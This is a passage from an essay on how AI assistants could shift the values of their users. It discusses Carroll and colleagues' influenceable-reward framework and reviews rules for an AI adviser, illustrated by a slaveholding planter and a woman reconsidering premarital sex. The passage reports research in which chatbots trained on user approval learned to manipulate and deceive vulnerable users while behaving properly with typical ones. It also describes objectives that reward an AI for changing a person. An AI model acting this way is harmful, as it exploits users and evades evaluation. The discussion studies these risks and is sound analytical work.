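| 1 | 0.006 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

People now fall behind for two reasons, and their effects multiply. At full use, conditions move three times as fast and AI influence doubles the delay, so people end up six times as far behind. Even an assistant with no influence on anyone's opinions would leave people 0.12 behind at full use, so rules against manipulation would solve only part of the problem.

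The alignment gap now grows as people use AI more, but it still depends on how fast conditions are changing, not on how much the assistant influences its user. People's distrust of a badly matched assistant would do little to slow the process. At a gap of 0.06, they would still use it about 98 percent of the time. Use would fall by half only if the gap reached about 0.37, which would require conditions to change more than eighteen times as fast as they did without AI.

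AI could also move conditions toward the values people already have. If each step moved conditions 0.002 in one direction and full use of AI moved them 0.002 back, there would be no lag and no gap. Suppose an aging population meant that more people had to look after their parents in person, and care robots removed exactly that need. Nobody would have to change their view of what children owe their parents, and everyone would seem well adapted, but which view fitted would depend on AI. In Hardt's terms, a developer could no longer treat E as a stable signal, because E would partly be a product of the system she was trying to correct.

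### An AI that cannot cheat

In all these models, people change their minds, whereas Ao and Wu model selection among existing views. This selection can make a population less cooperative even if every AI does exactly what its user chose.

People in the model meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 3. If both cheat, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Selfish people care only about these earnings, so they always cheat if they can. Conditional cooperators also get satisfaction worth 3 when both sides cooperate, so they value mutual cooperation at 6, more than the 5 they could earn by cheating a cooperative partner.

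Nobody can tell which kind of person she has met. Suppose a conditional cooperator thinks her partner will cooperate with probability q. Cooperating is worth 6q to her, and cheating is worth 5q + (1 − q), or 4q + 1. She cooperates if

6q ≥ 4q + 1

which means that q must be at least one half. Since selfish people always cheat, q can't be higher than the share of conditional cooperators in the population. If they make up 40 percent, they all cheat out of caution, and everyone earns 1. Neither kind does better than the other, so their shares stay the same.

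Now suppose each person chooses between an AI that can only cooperate and one that leaves her free to cheat, and her partner can see which she has chosen. A conditional cooperator with an unrestricted AI will cooperate with someone whose AI cannot cheat, because she knows she won't be cheated. If x is the share of conditional cooperators, the first of them to adopt the restricted AI can expect a payoff of 6x, compared with 1 if she keeps the unrestricted one. She therefore gains by adopting it when x is above one sixth. This means the restricted AI can start cooperation when x is between one sixth and one half, where conditional cooperators are too few to trust each other without it.

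At 40 percent, most conditional cooperators (70 percent) adopt the restricted AI. The others keep an unrestricted one, which still lets them cooperate with those who have committed themselves and protects them against cheats. Conditional cooperators now earn an average of about 1.31 in money or goods, not counting their satisfaction, and selfish people earn 2.12. Everyone is better off, but selfish people gain most, because they can see whose AI cannot cheat them back.

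Ao and Wu assume that the kind of person who earns more becomes more common. The share of conditional cooperators then falls from 40 percent toward one sixth, and fewer people use the restricted AI, until nobody uses it and everyone cheats and earns 1 again. Without the AI, the share of conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40 percent. A survey taken soon after the AI arrived would have found more cooperation and higher earnings, but no evidence of the later decline.

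The decline depends on strong assumptions. In the model, partners meet only once and at random, so an honest person can't build a reputation or stick with people she trusts. Earnings alone determine which kind of person becomes more common, whereas in the history of slavery and sexual morality, parents and churches kept passing on views that were unprofitable. Ao and Wu also don't estimate how fast the decline would happen, and it could take centuries.

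They also test other assumptions. If people can see their partner's AI only half the time, the restricted AI is less useful, because a commitment can't win trust when nobody sees it. Conditional cooperators give the AI up sooner, and their share of the population stops declining at a third instead of a sixth. If the restriction fails in 20 percent of meetings, leaving the user free to cheat, others still trust her enough to cooperate, and she can sometimes protect herself. The AI therefore stays attractive for longer, and the share of conditional cooperators falls to one seventh, lower than when the restriction always works.

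The most hopeful change is to let people refuse a partner after seeing that partner's AI. Suppose both kinds of people use the restricted AI and refuse to deal with anyone who does not. A selfish person who switched to an unrestricted AI would have nobody to cheat. So she keeps the restricted one, everyone earns 3, and the share of cooperative people no longer shrinks.

But other outcomes could also last once people had settled into them, and in those selfish people may still do better. Suppose a refused deal leaves each side with 0.5, and conditional cooperators make up 10 percent of the population. They might all use the restricted AI and refuse everyone else, while selfish people use free AIs and deal only with each other. Most of the cooperators' meetings then end in refusal, so they earn 0.75 on average, compared with 0.95 for selfish people. With the right to refuse, selfish people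 can keep an advantage until the cooperative share falls to one twelfth, whereas the decline would have stopped at one sixth without it.

Ao and Wu do not predict which outcome a society would reach. The good outcome requires nearly everyone to expect that others will turn away users of free AIs, so a marketplace that admitted only restricted AIs might bring it about more reliably than individual refusals. Either way, people need to know what a partner's AI can do. The Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between AI agents, already requires each agent to publish a card listing its provider, version and capabilities, but the card does not certify that the agent cannot cheat.

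## Which values an AI should follow when it helps to change them

Developers usually train AI systems as if users' preferences never changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines what happens when preferences do change and the system can influence them. In one example, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. It is unclear which instruction the assistant should obey. The problem is worse if its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, because it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than urging her to eat well. She would then end up satisfied with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

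### Scoring an assistant when its user changes

Researchers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the AI takes an action, the action changes the state of the world, and a reward function gives the result a score. The AI should find the policy, or way of choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. Carroll and colleagues add the user's state of mind, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change θ as well as the world, and

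R_θ(s, a, s′)

is the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to action a when it takes the world from s to s′. If no policy is best by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

For example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob rates seeing them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer who rates seeing more at +100. If the AI stops, he returns to his original state of mind. The original Bob wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, and the believer wants it always to show them. Most people would side with the original Bob, but the ratings alone give no reason to. The same ratings could describe a man who dreads exercise until he takes it up, or a slaveholder whom an AI turns into an abolitionist.

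Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers could give an AI in such situations.

| What the AI maximizes | Case for it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each moment's score, as the person rates it at the time | She is the one living through that moment | The AI often gains by changing her |
| The scores she gives at the end, looking back | People may judge better in hindsight | Anything that leaves her approving counts as success |
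| The scores her original self would give | Changing her mind earns the AI no credit | It can lock in her old preferences |
| The scores of the selves she would have had without the AI | She can still develop in her own way | The AI can't help her do better than that, and may still influence her |
| Each moment's score, with a ban on altering how her preferences develop | It rules out influence | Often only inaction complies |
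| The next step's score alone | The AI can't plan slow manipulation | Quick tricks still work, and the AI is less capable |
| The scores of one "correct" self | It works if the choice is right | Somebody has to choose |
| A policy that each of her possible selves likes at least as much as having no AI | No self ends up worse off | One dissenting self can block everything |

The first objective is appealing because it lets Bob judge his own life as he lives it, but it can also reward the AI for changing him. Suppose doing nothing scores 0. Showing him conspiracy theories three times in a row scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the AI does best by converting him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for an AI that can change a person permanently. If the changed person would on average be more satisfied than the unchanged one could be, an AI that plans far enough ahead always scores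 higher under this objective by changing her. Recommendation systems that learn from users' clicks over time have a similar objective. Chatbots that learn from people's ratings are closer to the second, because raters judge an answer after it may already have flattered or misled them.

Having the AI plan fewer steps ahead would protect Bob, because converting him brings no benefit until the third step. But a misleading headline gets a click immediately and loses the reader's trust only later, so an AI that considers only the next step will choose it.

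Using a person's original preferences does not rule out influence either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition will encourage him to become one. He becomes a poet and dislikes it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because it judges the outcome only by his original preferences.

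The last objective in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It permits only influence that all of a person's possible selves would accept, such as good teaching. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this standard, and Kanwal and Tran object that an AI following it would often do nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that this is the proposal's main weakness. They conclude that developers must either build very cautious systems or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong.

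Later experiments suggest that the risk is more than theoretical. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on approval from simulated users, and the chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, so a test on typical users would have missed the problem. Real people may be harder to manipulate than simulated ones. Still, according to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), current training methods continue to treat preferences as static and largely the same for everyone.

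### Two people with an adviser

Two imaginary users can help compare the proposed rules. The first is a planter who is 25 in 1790 and 75 in 1840. In both years he asks an AI adviser whether to free the people he enslaves. His opinions follow those of many leading Southerners, so he calls slavery a necessary evil in 1790 and, after decades of growing cotton, a positive good in 1840. The second is a single woman who is 20 in 1968 and 35 in 1983. In both years she asks whether it would be wrong to sleep with her boyfriend. Like most American women in the 1968 poll, she disapproves at first, but by 1983 she has changed her mind.

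Most readers today will want the adviser to urge the planter in both years to free enslaved people. They will also want it to respect the woman's new opinion in 1983. So they want it to resist the planter's change of view but accept the woman's.

### Keep the values people had at the start

An adviser that keeps to its user's original values has less to gain from changing them. It also lets people protect themselves against later weakness, as Alice tried to do.

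In 1840 such an adviser would still treat slavery as an evil and look for a safe way for the planter to end it. Most readers want roughly this answer, but the adviser gives it only because its developers happened to record the planter's values in 1790. If they had recorded them in 1840, it would still have called slavery a positive good after emancipation. In 1983 it would still be repeating to the woman the views she held at 20.

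Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with a therapy chatbot. If a patient approves of his unhealthy habits of thought when the developers record his preferences, the chatbot may encourage these habits even though he would otherwise have come to question them. Recording his preferences again every year might not help, because by then the chatbot may have persuaded him to keep those habits.

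### Follow present values

An adviser that follows its user's present values treats her as an adult who may change her mind. In 1983 it accepts the woman's more tolerant view. Most readers will agree with that result, but the adviser would have accepted a view she had picked up from propaganda just as readily. In 1840 it helps the planter keep the people he enslaves and perhaps buy more.

One could object that the adviser has misunderstood the planter. Kanwal and Tran distinguish passing wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values, and a person can have all of these at once. The planter wants a good harvest, but he probably also believes that it is wrong to make a human being suffer for no good reason. An adviser could appeal to that belief. But the adviser would then have to decide which of the planter's present values matter most, and the planter would probably answer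 that Africans were better off as slaves.

Another problem is that an adviser can help to create the values it follows. One that plans ahead has a reason to make its user easier to satisfy. Even one that does not plan ahead may have spent fifty years giving the planter arguments for what he already wanted to do, in which case the values it followed in 1840 would be partly a result of its own advice.

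### Follow what people would accept on reflection

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought more carefully. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. Applied to one person, the rule can correct both her old values and her new ones. Many of the planter's arguments relied on false claims about Africans, so he might have favored freeing people in both years if he had known those claims were false. The woman might have realized that she had opposed premarital sex in 1968 mostly because she feared pregnancy, which the pill had made less likely.

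Nobody can observe what a person would think after ideal reflection, so the adviser has to guess, and its guess depends on what its developers count as reflection. If the planter only learns more facts and makes his values consistent, he might become a consistent defender of slavery who cares about nobody outside his own family. He is more likely to change his mind if he also has to listen to the people he holds. But developers might require him to listen because they already know which conclusion they want, and in that case the adviser gives the right answer only because its developers opposed slavery. (Signs of moral improvement that do not assume the conclusion might help, but most of them rely on some moral premise.)

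The woman's case is also uncertain because she may have disapproved in 1968 out of a belief that God forbids sex before marriage, and more reflection might then have confirmed her view. Two thoughtful women could end up disagreeing, and the adviser would then have to tell them different things.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that a person may never be able to reach her ideal state of mind. If she can't, an adviser that acts on what she would want in that state would be overruling what she wants now for the sake of a version of her that will never exist.

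### Weigh past, present and future selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group whose members are her selves at different times. He argues that she should choose by a weighted average of their values:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

Here U₁ is how much her first self values an outcome, α₁ is the weight that self gets, and so on. The weights add up to 1.

Future selves count because they have to live with the decision. More surprisingly, Pettigrew argues that past selves count too. He imagines Blandine, who for years wanted to be a musician. She gave up time with her friends to practise, and worked hard at school so she could support herself. Then she lost interest in music and wanted to study physics. When friends ask her to join a band, Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable for her to give some weight to what her earlier selves wanted, because their sacrifices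 helped her get a place at university. He compares her to a young woman who takes account of her dead grandmother's wish that she go to university, because her grandmother gave up a great deal to educate her.

A rule like this avoids basing the whole decision on one moment in a person's life, but it is hard to find weights that work for both the planter and the woman. Suppose, using invented numbers on a scale from −10 to 10, that the planter rates freeing people at 2 in 1790 and at −8 in 1840. With equal weights the average is −3, so the adviser helps him keep people enslaved. It favors freeing them only if his 1790 self has more than 80 percent of the weight. Suppose the woman rates sex before marriage at −6 in 1968 and at 4 in 1983. The adviser accepts it only if her 1968 self has less than 40 percent of the weight. No fixed weight for earlier selves would therefore lead the adviser both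 to favor freeing people and to accept sex before marriage. Developers could choose different weights for different questions, but they would need a reason other than the answers they hoped to get.

Pettigrew's argument for counting past values covers only values that were permissible to hold. If the adviser applied the same limit to present values, it could ignore the planter's approval of slavery. It would then give the right answer, but only because someone had already decided that approving of slavery is impermissible.

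An AI adviser that gives weight to its user's future values would also have a reason to influence them, because it could do well by making her easy to please. The philosopher Simon Goldstein raises a similar problem when he applies Pettigrew's theory to AI systems that let people change the systems' goals. A system that gives weight to its future goals could do well by acquiring goals that are easy to satisfy, and Goldstein suggests a penalty to prevent this.

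### Accept only legitimate change

*The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts by the AI researcher Nora Ammann, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She calls a change legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whatever values it led to.

Ammann illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and goes to concerts until he enjoys them. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Finley has no opinion about jazz but comes to love it after a recommendation system keeps suggesting videos about it. Daniel's change seems legitimate, Elsa's does not, and Finley's is somewhere in between. Ammann thinks the difference depends largely on how much each person directed the change and could have stopped or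 reversed it.

The woman's change of mind probably passes this test, because she could see how her friends' lives had turned out, think about it and go back to her old view. But the planter's may pass too, since nobody drugged him and he chose his own newspapers. If his change was legitimate, the adviser should not have hindered it. One could answer that it was illegitimate because he profited from it and because Southerners had silenced slavery's critics. This is plausible, but it adds a condition about self-interest and open debate to Ammann's condition about control.

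Ammann's rule would also forbid some changes that most people would welcome. She accepts that it would rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could back out, but she thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk something much worse.

Another test is whether the person wants their preferences to change. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to care a little more about fun. Giang expects this to happen if he spends more time with his friend Gail. An AI that encouraged him to see her would influence him in a way he approves of. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models should let people state directly how they want their preferences to change, and Kanwal and Tran would use these statements to limit how far an AI may influence someone.

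This test is practical because an adviser can simply ask. But preferences about preferences change as well. In 1968 the woman might have hated the idea of becoming more relaxed about sex, and in 1983 she might have been glad that she had. The planter might have been ashamed in 1790 to learn what he would later believe, and by 1840 he might have thought his younger self naive. The adviser still has to choose between the person's earlier and later preferences.

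Under all five rules, the adviser consults only the person who asks for advice. The woman's decision mostly affects her and her boyfriend, but the planter's determines what happens to the people he holds, who cannot consult his adviser. Readers want the adviser to respect the woman's view and resist the planter's, and this difference explains why better than anything about how the two views changed. An adviser therefore also needs limits on what it will help one person do to another, which none of the five rules provides.

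### Telling a change of mind from noise

An AI has to detect a change in someone's values before it can give weight to it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, November 2025) reports how often people give different answers to the same moral question. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including how many years of life the patient would gain, how many children depended on them and how many violent crimes they had committed. Each session had 60 questions. Six of them came up twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order so that people would not recognize them. The results cover 404 people who gave valid answers in three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

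On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the question. They were most consistent when seven features favored one patient and only one favored the other.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to see which features mattered to them. The further apart two sessions were, the less these models matched, though the relationship was weak. Some people came to rely more on the feature they cared about most. They may have worked out what they believed, or they may have been tired and taken a shortcut. Others kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. Keswani and colleagues point out that people's choices alone don't show why they changed.

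Unsteady answers also made people harder for AI to predict. When the researchers trained a separate model on each person's answers, the error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. For a single language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points.

Suppose a user answers a yes-or-no question against her real view 10 percent of the time. If an AI assistant asks her the question in January and again in June, her answers will differ 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) even though her view has stayed the same. With error rates of 6 and 20 percent, they will differ 11 and 32 percent of the time. If the assistant asks five times on each occasion and uses the majority answer, an error rate of 10 percent will make the two majority answers differ less than 2 percent of the time. This works only if the errors are independent,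 which they may not be, since people may tire of the question or remember what they said.

Averages over many people are more reliable, because slips in opposite directions partly cancel. With a slip rate of 10 percent, a real rise in approval from 15 to 45 percent would look like a rise from 22 to 46 percent. Random slips therefore can't explain the change in American women's views of premarital sex between 1968 and 1983, although differences between the two polls might explain part of it.

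The kidney study is also limited because it lasted only days and its participants were not doctors making real decisions. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, only a third completed at least three sessions, and those who stayed may have been unusually steady.

Someone may clearly change how she acts without changing what she values. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew suspects that Bill's values haven't changed and that fear is tempting him to act against them, just as someone who cares about her health may still take another chocolate. An AI assistant that inferred values from behavior alone would conclude that his values had changed.

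### Practical measures and their costs

Developers can record people's values before they release a system. Without such a record, it will be hard to tell later whether the system changed its users' values, just as it is hard to tell how the tractor affected white Southerners' attitudes. Researchers should ask the important questions more than once and ask people for their reasons. The main danger is to privacy, since a government or employer could misuse a file of people's moral and political opinions. How researchers ask can also change the answers. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people liked a medical treatment more when told how many patients survived than when told how many died, although the numbers were equivalent. A record from 2026 would describe people already influenced by phones and social media, so it could serve as a baseline but not as a standard for what they ought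 to believe.

To find out whether the AI caused a change, researchers also need a comparison group without access to the AI, which they could create by giving some people access a year later than others. Checking how well an assistant matches its user is no substitute, because in the basic model by Tomašev and colleagues the match is just as close when the assistant is holding the user back. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 40 and 45 percent approval, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group, or about 2,400 with a slip rate of 10 percent.

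Even a large study can miss harm to a few people. If an assistant manipulates 2 percent of its users and raises their approval of something by 50 points, the average rises by only one point. Researchers would have to look separately at people who are likely to be vulnerable. People who wait a year for access also miss whatever good the assistant does in that time, and they may pick up new views from friends who already have it. Researchers also can't use a comparison group to learn what happens when AI changes jobs or customs for everyone, because people without access live in the same changed society.

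Another precaution is to keep the old options available. If a town closes its counseling service because most residents prefer chatbots, those who change their minds can't go back to it. Keeping it open lets them switch back, as Ammann's test requires, and may also show whether residents really prefer the chatbots or have only got used to them. Southern states removed an option when they restricted slaveholders' right to free the people they enslaved.

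The town would have to pay counselors whom few people visit, and a company that kept human staff could lose business to one that did not. Some people also have good reasons to make a choice irreversible. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando wants to sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, because he expects that when he is old he will prefer to leave the money to his children. A rule that kept every option open would prevent him from signing.

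Some changes, such as replacing most of a country's teachers with AI, are too large to leave to individual users. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, and that everyone with a stake help negotiate them. In one small trial of public involvement in 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic then trained a model on the results.

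Public decisions are slow, and majorities can be wrong. South Carolina's voters in 1840 would have sided with the planter. Enslaved people were more than half of the state's population, so the result would probably have been different if everyone affected could have voted. But a vote of all American adults in 1968 might well have gone against the woman. She would have needed a right to make that decision herself, whatever the majority thought.
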